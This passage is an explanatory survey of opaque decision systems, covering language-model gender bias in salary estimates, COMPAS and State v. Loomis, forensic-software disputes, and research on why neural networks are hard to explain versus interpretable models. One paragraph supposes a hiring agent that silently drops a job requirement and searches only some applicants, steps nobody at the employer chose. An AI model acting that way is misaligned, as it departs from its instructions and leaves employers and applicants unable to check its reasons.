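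They then asked five models, most of them older or small, to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation. Each model did this once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. The male version got the higher average salary in all ten cases, by 1% to 2.8%.

Because the wording had changed along with the name, the researchers ran another test with four of the models on 300 résumés, pairing male names with female-style wording and the reverse. Male-style wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role. A male name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the four models in the ordinary recruiter's role, but for only one in the expert's role.

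The two studies overlap most directly on GPT-4o-mini. Gao's team found that it favoured women for a phone screen, while Keita's team found that it estimated salaries $899 higher for men in the ordinary recruiter's role. The follow-up test resolves most of this conflict, because the wording accounted for this model's salary gap and the name had no clear effect.

But wording can't explain everything. Both teams tested a DeepSeek model, possibly in different versions. With the wording held fixed, a male name raised the model's salary estimate by about 1.5%, whereas in the earlier study its rate of yes answers was 2.1 percentage points higher for female names. A model can apparently favour women on one hiring question and men on another, so an employer can't learn much about its own screening from an audit that used a different question.

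A manager who read only the written recommendations would have had almost no hint that names were affecting the salary estimates. When Keita and colleagues changed only the name, title and pronouns, the share of words suggesting warmth or assertiveness shifted detectably in just one of 16 comparisons, and that shift was in the opposite direction to the main pattern. The models wrote the recommendations separately from the salary estimates, so the recommendations were not explanations of the salaries.

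### COMPAS

Criminal justice agencies used risk scores long before language models. The best known is COMPAS, which Northpointe developed in 2004. It has 137 items and takes about an hour, including an interview, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*. The items cover criminal history, the current charge, family, friends, work, housing, leisure and attitudes.

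The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes the report that COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, produces. The report lists the person's needs, such as housing or treatment for drug use, and has three bars that score, from one to ten, the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new offence and of a violent one. The tool calculates these scores by comparing the person with a group of others. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and past failures on supervision, will score medium or high for violence even without a violent offence on record. It expects its staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases.

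Corrections staff were the intended users of the scores and still use them to plan supervision and treatment. Judges began to see the scores because officials attached them to the reports courts receive before sentencing.

COMPAS is opaque chiefly because Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the answers. Researchers have matched its accuracy with a few simple facts about a defendant, so there is little sign that the task needs a formula too complex for people to follow. Northpointe, now called Equivant, also sells a revised version, COMPAS-R, which it advertises in *Risk Needs Assessments* as "point-additive" and "transparent". A defence lawyer could check an additive score of that kind by hand if the points were public.

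*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants. The reporters compared the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did later. Black defendants were far more likely than White ones to be wrongly rated higher-risk, and White defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated low-risk.

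Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that a given score meant much the same risk for both groups. An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose that in each of two groups, the police later rearrest 60% of the people labelled high-risk and 20% of those labelled low-risk, so each label means the same risk in both groups. In the first group, 50 of 100 people are labelled high-risk. Of the 60 who are never rearrested, 20, or a third, had that label. In the second group, only 20 of 100 people are labelled high-risk. Of the 72 who are never rearrested, eight, or 11%, had that label. When rearrest rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally can't mean the same risk in each group and also mislabel the same share of people who are never rearrested.

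The reporters, like the investigators in Wisconsin's schools, needed the scores and outcomes but not the formula. Publishing the formula would not have settled their dispute with Northpointe, because the dispute was about what counts as fair.

### *State v. Loomis*

Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His COMPAS report rated him a high risk for reoffending on all three of its bar charts. The judge mentioned the report, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five on supervision.

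Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the secrecy of COMPAS kept him from checking that the information used against him was accurate, that a score drawn from group data denied him an individual sentence, and that the score took account of his sex. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

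The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016. On accuracy, the majority reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge and could correct the answers to the 21 questions it listed, such as his number of arrests. He could also argue that other facts about him showed the score to be wrong. These options protect a defendant against a clerk's error in the record but much less against an error in the formula, because nobody could tell from the answers whether twelve arrests had changed the score by one point or five.

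Loomis said COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said the tool only compared men with other men. Neither side could prove its account because the formula was secret, though anyone with access to it could have settled the question quickly. The court decided that the question did not matter, because using sex in either way made the scores more accurate.

The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. They may not use one to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live under supervision in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must now carry written warnings:

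- The company has withheld how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups and cannot pick out a high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as higher-risk.
- The comparison uses a national sample, and nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- The developers made it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

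Judges can learn from these warnings to treat the score carefully, but not how far to discount it or in which direction. The court avoided the harder problem of a score that changes a sentence, because the sentencing judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer accepted that the other reasons could support it. On those facts, the score did not harm Loomis and was of little use to the court. A defendant whose sentence does change because of a score still has no way to examine how it was calculated.

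Two of the justices who agreed with the result had reservations. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". The court had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy.

### Defendants who asked for the source code

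Forensic software raises the same problem when courts decide guilt. When a crime-scene sample contains several people's DNA, programs such as TrueAllele estimate how much more probable the data are if the defendant contributed to the mixture than if a stranger did. A laboratory can test such a program on mixtures it made itself, but it has no known answer to check the result against for the sample in the case. Some defendants have therefore asked to see the source code.

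Courts have disagreed about whether defendants may examine the software used to produce evidence against them. In 2015 a California appeals court overturned an order that would have made Cybergenetics, which owns the DNA-analysis program TrueAllele, give its code to Martell Chubbs, who faced a murder charge. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court allowed another murder defendant's experts to examine the same program, under an order protecting the company's secrets.

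New York City's crime laboratory wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to show the code to the defence. Nathaniel Adams, an expert who examined the code, found that the program left some data out of its calculations and that users would not have known this. The laboratory defended the program. Adams found the fault because he could read the code, and people are unlikely to find faults of this kind from outcomes alone.

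Face recognition affects defendants at an earlier stage, when police are looking for suspects. The software compares a face in, say, security footage with a database and returns a list of likely matches, from which an investigator decides which to pursue. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant information about the system that had led police to him, including its error rates. A defendant would probably learn less from source code here than in the DNA cases, because the behaviour of modern systems depends mostly on trained weights. Error rates and the other faces on the list may be more useful.

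### Risk scores in use in 2026

COMPAS is still in use despite the controversy over it. In its report on the 2025 financial year, the Wisconsin Department of Corrections says it uses COMPAS from a person's arrival in custody onward, and that the results affect programmes and supervision. Other tools are much more common for decisions about release before trial. *National Tools*, an undated count of US jurisdictions, lists COMPAS in at least 11 counties with 4.3 million people, and the Public Safety Assessment in five states and 59 more counties with 56.3 million. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine factors, and anyone can look up how many points each one adds. California's courts have published validation studies of it and three other pretrial tools, collected on the Judicial Council of California's *Pretrial Release* page.

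Michigan, which holds about 32,000 prisoners, planned to start testing a new AI system to predict violence at selected men's prisons on 1 December 2026 (Cartwright, 2026, *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, Newsweek). The state developed it with Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation, to help assign prisoners to security levels, which affect how freely they can move and whether they can take part in some education and job training. Staff will be able to analyse the system's data continuously instead of at scheduled reviews. Officials expect it to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but their announcement did not explain how they calculated that figure.

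## Why the reasoning is hard to explain

The systems described so far were hard to explain for different reasons. Northpointe withheld the COMPAS formula. New York's crime laboratory had to show its DNA program to the defence, but only someone who could read code could have found the fault in it. Wisconsin's dropout model combined so many decision trees that a counsellor could not have followed it even with access to all of them. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* identifies three sources of opacity that match these cases: deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical training, and a mismatch between the scale of the mathematics and the scale of human reasoning.

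Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, build on this typology but argue that secrecy and lack of training are old problems. A lender could also keep a paper rulebook secret, to protect its investment or stop applicants from gaming the rules. The paper argues that machine learning is different because its models can be inscrutable, nonintuitive or both. An *inscrutable* model has rules so numerous, complex and interdependent that people cannot follow them even with full access. A *nonintuitive* model may be easy to follow, but it relies on statistical relationships that nobody can make sense of. Selbst and Barocas borrow an example from the law professor Paul Ohm, who imagined marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit those people eat for breakfast. The marketers could easily follow such a rule without knowing why it worked.

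People need a usable description of the rules when a model is inscrutable, and an explanation of why the rules are what they are when it is nonintuitive. Selbst and Barocas doubt some critics' view that developers could avoid nonintuitive models by relying on causes instead of correlations, because the causes of human behaviour can be as tangled and surprising as any correlation. They also point out that people can't judge whether a model makes sense unless they can follow it, so the first step is to deal with its complexity.

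### Too many parts, and too many combinations

A formula that multiplies each of ten input features by a weight and adds up the results can fit on an index card, and each weight can be understood on its own. If the weight for emergency visits is 0.3, one more visit adds 0.3 to the total, whatever else is in the record.

A small neural network might take 100 input features and pass them through two layers of 256 units each to a single output. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The weights and constants of the first layer, the second layer and the output come to

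$$(100 \times 256 + 256) + (256 \times 256 + 256) + (256 + 1) = 91{,}905$$

Reading these numbers at one per second would take more than 25 hours. Current language models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of such numbers (Tran, 2026, *Brokerage in the Black Box*).

The effect of one feature in a network depends on the others, and this is a greater obstacle to explanation than the length of the calculation. The dependence arises from the step that turns negative totals into zero. For example, a unit may receive two facts about a job applicant, a gap in employment and a change of career, each coded as 1 if true and 0 if false. Each fact has a weight of 1, and the unit adds a constant of −1. If both facts are true, the unit outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. The unit therefore detects the combination, and a reader who saw only the weight of 1 on the gap would wrongly conclude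 that a gap always affects the output.

100 features can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Many of these combinations may make no difference in a given network, but nobody can tell which ones do by looking at the weights one at a time. The network's second layer then combines the outputs of the first, which are already combinations of features.

Selbst and Barocas describe four mathematical properties that affect how easily people can follow a model. In a *linear* model, the output changes at a steady rate as an input changes. In a *monotonic* one, the rate may vary but the direction does not. A good sepsis model can't be monotonic in body temperature, since both a fever and an abnormally low temperature can signal sepsis. In a *continuous* model, small changes in an input have small effects, whereas a decision tree that splits patients at age 65 can change someone's score on their 65th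 birthday. *Dimensionality* is the number of features, and people can picture a relationship among two or three variables but not among 100. On their account, a model is inscrutable when people can't work out in their heads what it would do with a given case. However, someone who can work this out may still not know why the model behaves as it does.

### Units that stand for several things at once

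A network is hard to read partly because often none of its units stands for something people recognise, such as "recent surgery". A single unit can take part in representing several unrelated concepts, which *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a significant obstacle. A network can also spread one concept over many units.

Suppose two units in a network output (1, 0) for a patient who has had surgery, (−0.5, 0.87) for one with diabetes and (−0.5, −0.87) for one who smokes. A unit in the next layer can test for diabetes by multiplying the two outputs by weights of −0.5 and 0.87 and adding the results. The total is about 1 for the patient with diabetes and −0.5 for the other two, which the network turns into zero. Other weights pick out surgery or smoking in the same way. The two units together store three concepts, so the first unit takes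 part in all three and neither unit stands for diabetes alone.

When concepts share the same units, the model represents them less accurately if they occur together. If a patient has had surgery and also has diabetes, the outputs add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the test for each condition gives about 0.5 instead of 1. Sharing units therefore works best for concepts that seldom occur together, which is true of most pairs of facts about the world. It also means that an engineer who switches off one unit to see what it does affects several concepts at once.

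### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The fitting procedure keeps whatever predicts the outcome in the training data, even though it may be unrelated to the outcome elsewhere. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported on networks they had trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai patients' images showed pneumonia, against about 1% at the other institution. The networks could identify where an image came from almost perfectly, partly from features such as the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Ranking the images by institution alone would have given an AUC of 0.86 for detecting pneumonia.

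The networks did worse on images from new hospitals in three of five comparisons. Testing them on more images from the original hospitals would have missed this, because the markers are as useful there as they were in training. A radiologist would also be unlikely to suspect the markers. If asked why the network had flagged a patient, the radiologist would probably look at the lungs, find some cloudiness and give that as the reason, which might be wrong.

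Photographs can mislead a network in the same way. Tran cites image models that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. Ordinary records contain shortcuts too. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, points out that a credit model could easily learn that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans, though dressing well does not make anyone creditworthy. The first Epic sepsis model had a similar fault because it used antibiotic orders. A shortcut is usually easy to understand once someone has found it, but it is hard to find among tens of thousands of unlabeled weights.

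### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even a complete account of one model leaves out that the developer could easily have ended up with another that is about as accurate but treats some people differently. Starting the fitting from different random numbers, or dropping a feature that overlaps with others, may produce such a model. This is called *model multiplicity*, or the Rashomon effect, a name the statistician Leo Breiman took from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

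If two models predict a yes-or-no outcome and each is right for 90% of people, they can disagree about at most 20% of people, and only if they never make the same mistake. For a noisier prediction, where each is right for 70% of people, the limit rises to 60%. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites evidence that predictions vary most for people near the cut-off, where a small difference can turn a yes into a no, and that the variation disproportionately affects minority groups. It also cites a 2022 paper by Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, who speak of a "crisis of justifiability". If a lender's model refuses someone a loan and an equally accurate model would have approved it, the lender can't give a good reason for using the first.

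In practice the disagreement can be much smaller than the limit. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) fitted many similarly accurate models to predict whether prison inmates would reoffend. Although the models' weights differed, their predictions agreed substantially more often than in the worst case. The paper also tested a simple remedy, giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the models assigned, and found it effective. This suits a setting where doubt should count in a person's favour. It would do little for an employer with one vacancy, who would still have to choose between applicants after giving each their best score.

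Multiplicity also occurs in interpretable models, including the recidivism models. An applicant can receive a correct list of the features that lowered their score and never learn that an equally good model would have passed them. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes that developers measure how much the competing models disagree about each person, to identify people whose result depends on the choice of model. Whether those people lose anything depends on how the human decision-maker uses the score. Most research has not tested this, according to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026).

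### The cost of answering "why"

People cannot read a black-box model's reasoning, and mathematicians have proved that some kinds of explanation are also hard for computers to produce.

Suppose a hospital gives patients 5 points for heart failure, 3 for a recent emergency visit, 2 for a new prescription and 1 for living alone, and flags anyone with at least 7. A patient with all four has 11 points. Sorting the points from largest to smallest gives two exact explanations for the flag. Removing heart failure alone would lower the total to 6 and reverse the result. Heart failure and the emergency visit add up to 8, so those two facts guarantee the flag regardless of the other two.

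Sorting does not work for a network, because the effect of one fact depends on the others. To confirm that ten yes-or-no facts out of 100 guarantee an output, a computer might have to check all of the roughly 10<sup>27</sup> ways to fill in the other 90. Clever methods can often skip most of them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves results about when such methods can work in every case. In the table, "fast" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means nobody knows a method that is always fast, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

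| Question about one output | Decision tree | Linear formula | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Do these particular facts guarantee it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| If we know only some of the facts, how many ways of filling in the rest give a "yes"? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

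"Harder still" means that the problem would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve ordinary hard problems instantly, because the computer would have to search through many sets of facts and the check on each set is itself hard. The two "hard" entries in the bottom row also differ in practice. A fast method can closely approximate the count for a linear formula, but under standard assumptions no fast method can do so for a network.

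These results broadly support the common belief that networks are harder to explain than simple formulas or trees. But they are worst-case results, which rule out a fast method that works for every network. A particular hospital's network may be much easier to explain. Computing time is also different from human understanding. Most people would call a small decision tree readable, yet one of the four questions is computationally hard for trees. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

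One way to make the task easier might be to accept an explanation that usually holds instead of always. Formally, a set *S* of features explains the output *f*(*x*) for a person *x* if

$$\Pr\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big) \ge \delta$$

Here *z* is another case drawn from the data, *z<sub>S</sub>* = *x<sub>S</sub>* means that it matches the person on the features in *S*, and *δ* is a threshold. If *δ* is 95%, for example, at least 95% of the people who share these features get the same result.

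A computer that builds an explanation one fact at a time can go wrong, because adding a true and relevant fact can make the explanation worse. Suppose software rejects only applicants who have both a gap in employment and no reference, and all four combinations are equally common. An applicant with a gap and a reference passes, as do 75% of all applicants. If the explanation cites the gap, it gets worse, because only 50% of applicants with a gap pass. Adding the reference raises the figure to 100%, but the reference alone would have been enough.

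In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) proved that this problem disappears when the probability is averaged over everyone. Adding a feature then never makes the explanation worse, so a computer can quickly find a set of features, none of which can be removed, that accounts for a model's behaviour across a given dataset, even if the model is a neural network. For one person's result the task stays hard, and no fast method can guarantee an explanation within any fixed multiple of the smallest possible size. It is therefore easier to tell a hospital board what generally drives a model than to tell a patient what drove their own score.

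Much of the difficulty comes from interactions between features. Some networks process each feature separately and add up the results. Earlier work had shown that a computer can find the smallest set of facts that guarantees such a network's output. The number of checks this takes grows only in proportion to the number of features, and although each check can be slow, engineers have good software for it. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) proved in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that if features can interact, even in groups no larger than some fixed size, finding that set becomes as hard as it is for an unrestricted network.

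They also found two ways round this. A developer can design the network so that the interacting groups are sparse and overlap little, or ask for a stricter guarantee, which a computer can check group by group but which may require a longer list of facts than necessary. Across nine benchmarks, these methods gave much smaller explanations than standard methods did, and the networks they explained were more accurate than networks without interactions.

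### Criteria that nobody wrote

A fitted model is also hard to explain because no one wrote its rules. In an ordinary program, a person wrote each rule. Rystrøm and colleagues call such systems *hand-coded*, and warn that they can be confusing too, since no one can keep thousands of intersecting rules in mind. Their rules can also have unforeseen effects. For instance, a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months in a row may penalise women who took maternity leave. But an official can ask the person who wrote that rule what it was for, or look up the policy behind it. If a fitted model gives a feature a weight of 0.3, the only explanation is that this value fitted the data.

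Müller describes *unsupervised* learning, in which nobody tells the system which answers are correct or what kind of pattern to look for. The system sorts the data by whatever regularities it finds, which can include patterns that people weren't looking for and can't explain.

The criteria can also change after people have started to rely on them. A developer who refits a model on new data may alter every weight, so the explanation a hospital gave a patient in March may be wrong by June. Vendors' updates have the same effect, so an applicant's Workday grade may depend on which version of the software the employer uses. Epic's second sepsis model, which developers train on local patients, may weigh the same symptom differently at two hospitals.

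A model can also go wrong without changing, if the conditions in which it is used change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its Epic sepsis alerts. As Samuel Finlayson and colleagues explained in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021, the pandemic had brought in patients whose fevers were much less likely to mean bacterial sepsis. The formula had not changed since 2019, but an explanation such as "the patient has a fever" was no longer a good reason for an alert.

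Some of a language model's choices happen while it is running. It produces its answer a word or so at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. The software usually picks words partly at random, which is one reason its answers vary. An *agent* is a language model that can also use tools such as a web browser. Suppose an employer tells an agent to find the five best applicants for a job. The agent may search the web for some applicants but not others, or drop a requirement that few of them meet. Nobody at the company chose those steps, and the final shortlist may show no sign of them. If the employer keeps a log, it can see which applicants the agent looked up, but not necessarily why the agent looked up those and not others.

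Kroll, a computer scientist, calls it a category error to say that nobody can understand what a system does, because people build every system for some purpose and judge it fit for that purpose. If they applied a learning method to data without thinking about what it should capture, he would call the result malpractice rather than a mystery. His objection is useful because it draws attention to the people who scheduled the refitting, accepted the update or gave the agent its tools, and others can ask them for their reasons. But those reasons concern the system as a whole. An employer may have excellent grounds for using an agent and still be unable to tell the sixth-placed applicant why the fifth ranked higher.

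### Whether research can remove the opacity

Tran calls the opacity of large networks "structural and enduring", since even someone with full access to the weights may be unable to tell what led to an output. Müller goes further and proposes a category of "deep" opacity, which experts could not remove even with the developers' best help. Kroll holds that no system is wholly inscrutable and that policy should not accept the idea that some must be. They are partly talking about different things, because opacity has several causes and some are harder to remove than others.

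Secrecy is the easiest barrier to remove, because a court can order disclosure. A defendant who can afford a good expert can overcome a lack of training.

The proven limits on computing time look permanent, provided the usual assumptions hold, and they also apply to the search for *circuits*, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show mathematically that basic versions of this search are infeasible in the worst case, even if an approximate answer will do. But Kroll argued in 2018 that designers can avoid mathematical limits of this sort by building systems that are easier to examine, and the sparse networks of Refaeli and colleagues are an example. A hospital can take advantage of this when it chooses a new model, but not if it already has an ordinary network.

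Researchers have made the most progress in understanding how networks represent concepts. According to the developmental interpretability review, they first asked whether a network contains certain information, then whether a given part causes a given behaviour, and now ask what procedure connects input to output. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that researchers had deliberately picked tasks that were simple to define and study, and had done less well on arbitrary ones.

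Newer work has found problems with the circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that one common method finds markedly different circuits when researchers only paraphrase the prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), researchers mixed examples of two tasks that a model handles in different ways. Existing methods returned a single circuit that combined the two mechanisms but could still score well for faithfulness. The researchers address this by sorting the examples into groups before looking for circuits. Because researchers can identify and correct such faults, they are weak evidence that models will always be opaque, but they are a good reason for a court or hospital not to rely on these methods yet to explain one person's result.

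Some questions about a model's decisions would remain unanswered even if people could see everything happening inside the network. If a model relies on a relationship that makes no sense to anyone, seeing that relationship clearly will not explain it, although later research on patients or pupils might. And if two equally accurate models disagree about an applicant, even a full account of how the chosen model works cannot show that it was the right one to choose.

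## The case for using only models people can read

A hospital can choose not to use a neural network if nobody can follow how it scores patients. Rudin argues that this is the right choice for high-stakes decisions, and that developers should build an interpretable model from the start instead of building a black box and trying to explain it afterwards with a separate method.

An explanation of a black-box model is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first one's outputs. If the imitation were perfect, a hospital could use the simpler model instead of the black box. As long as the hospital needs the black box, the explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it agrees with the black box for 90% of patients, then for the other 10% it gives a different answer from the one it is supposed to explain.

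A doctor could catch those cases by running both models. But two models can agree on an output while using different facts. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in US data. A second model could imitate one of them well by using race, and a defendant would then hear that race caused a prediction even though the original model never received data on race. Rudin thinks ProPublica's reporters made this mistake when they fitted COMPAS scores with a model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

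An interpretable model avoids the problem because its explanation is the calculation itself. The argument for using only such models is weaker against explanations that don't try to imitate the whole model. For example, a lender may tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had owed $1,000 less. That can be exactly true, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Rudin answers that such statements do little to help people combine a score with facts missing from the database, as judges and doctors often must.

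### Points, rules and curves

A *points score* gives a person a few whole-number points and converts the total into a risk. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be back within a month. It gives 2 points for two or more admissions in the past year, and 1 point each for heart failure, for taking five or more medicines and for living alone. If *s* is the total, the risk is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-3)}}$$

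| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

A patient who lives alone and has heart failure and frequent admissions scores 4 points, which means a risk of 73%. If a clerk entered another person's admissions by mistake, the correct score is 2 points and the risk is 27%, which the patient could work out by hand. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a nurse who knows something the score leaves out can also estimate how many points it is worth.

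Rudin gives a real example of a scoring model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It uses the same curve, shifted by two points. The model adds a point for two or more prior arrests, another for five or more, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or over.

A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a person decides the result. Elaine Angelino and colleagues developed an algorithm called CORELS that finds such lists. On the Florida data that ProPublica had used, it produced this one for arrest within two years:

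- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Eric Loomis could not find out whether being male raised his COMPAS score. With this list, anyone can see that sex affects the prediction only from ages 18 to 20. They can also see that a man with two prior offences is reclassified as low-risk on his 24th birthday, and object to that.

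Both models look like something an expert might jot down, but a computer found them by searching for the lowest value of

$$\text{share of past cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

or, for points scores, a similar sum. The developer chooses *λ*, the price of complexity. If it is 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. The search is hard. With 20 features and whole-number points from −10 to 10, there are about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> possible scores. Newer algorithms can rule out most candidates without trying them, and CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute. One of Rudin's medical collaborators had spent months trying to build a points score by hand.

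An *additive model* is more flexible. It replaces the fixed points for each feature with a curve, and adds up the heights of the curves:

$$\text{total} = b_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, an S-shaped formula like the one above turns the total into a probability. The reader gets one graph per feature. The curve for body temperature can be high at both ends, as a good sepsis model needs, whereas with a single weight the score can only rise or only fall as temperature increases.

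The best-known version is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) describe how a computer fits one. It takes one feature at a time, uses only that feature to fit a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, and cycles through the features many times. Epic's second sepsis model also consists of a long series of small trees, but each of these EBM trees uses only one feature, so all the trees for that feature add up to a single curve. The computer then adds a limited number of two-feature terms, which people can view as coloured grids.

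### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, US researchers trained several models on the records of pneumonia patients to predict who would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another model was a set of rules, and one rule was that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors knew they were at especially high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that used predictions based on this pattern to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had kept these patients alive. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could not tell what else it had learned, so they chose a simpler and less accurate model.

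In 2015 Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original project, and his colleagues fitted an additive model with two-feature terms to the records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. One of the model's graphs showed the asthma effect again. Others showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. A doctor who saw these graphs could correct or delete them. Editing the graphs after fitting is better than removing asthma from the data beforehand, because the model would then shift part of the effect onto other features that asthma patients share. The additive model had an AUC of 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest, so in this case the researchers lost no accuracy by using a model they could read.

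The pneumonia case is the best evidence for readable models, because ordinary testing would have missed the fault. Checking predictions against later diagnoses had exposed the problems with Epic's first sepsis model. But the asthma patients in the pneumonia test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a model that rated asthma as protective would have scored better on the test. To spot the fault, though, the doctors had to know already that asthma was dangerous. They might have accepted an equally misleading curve for a blood test they knew less about.

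### What readability costs on tables of data

Few people would object to readable models if they were as accurate as black boxes. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data are a table of meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. One reason for her view is that if many different models fit the data about equally well (known as model multiplicity), some of them are probably simple.

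The three-rule list above predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right for about 67% of defendants in the Florida data, and COMPAS for about 65%. COMPAS is secret but not necessarily complex, since experts designed it by hand and Rudin believes people could read it if the company published it. Comparing it with an open model is therefore weak evidence about whether simple models match complex ones. But Dressel and Farid also tried a more flexible model with seven features, and it did no better than their formula.

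Researchers running the Fragile Families Challenge gave 160 teams data on about 4,000 US families, with nearly 13,000 facts about each, and asked them to predict six outcomes when the children were 15, including school grades and eviction. In 2020 the organisers reported that the best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple regression on four facts. They explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other outcomes. A complex model adds little accuracy when so much of the result depends on things nobody recorded. Many decisions in schools and courts rest on predictions of this kind.

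In 2022, Andrew Bell and colleagues measured how accurate models were and how well people understood them in two public-policy settings. They found no direct trade-off between the two, which weakens the argument that accuracy requires black boxes. But people understood black boxes that came with explanations about as well as the supposedly readable models, so the study also weakens the case for using only readable ones.

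Larger comparisons have mostly found that using readable models leads to little or no loss of accuracy. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more features, but their advantage had narrowed over the years. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared newer additive models with black boxes, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call their results strong evidence against the trade-off.

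*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) tested six methods on 24 real datasets about credit, marketing, health and prices, and counted the parts a reviewer would have to inspect. Two of the methods, both called IAIML, are the paper's own.

| Method | Average AUC | Average number of parts |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.909 | 3,051 tree endpoints |
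| EBM (additive) | 0.908 | 2,278 table cells |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.908 | 1,674 tree endpoints |
| RuleFit (weighted rules) | 0.900 | 133 rules and terms |
| IAIML-R (short patterns) | 0.900 | 140 patterns and features |
| IAIML-A (patterns and pairs) | 0.898 | 134 patterns, features and pairs |

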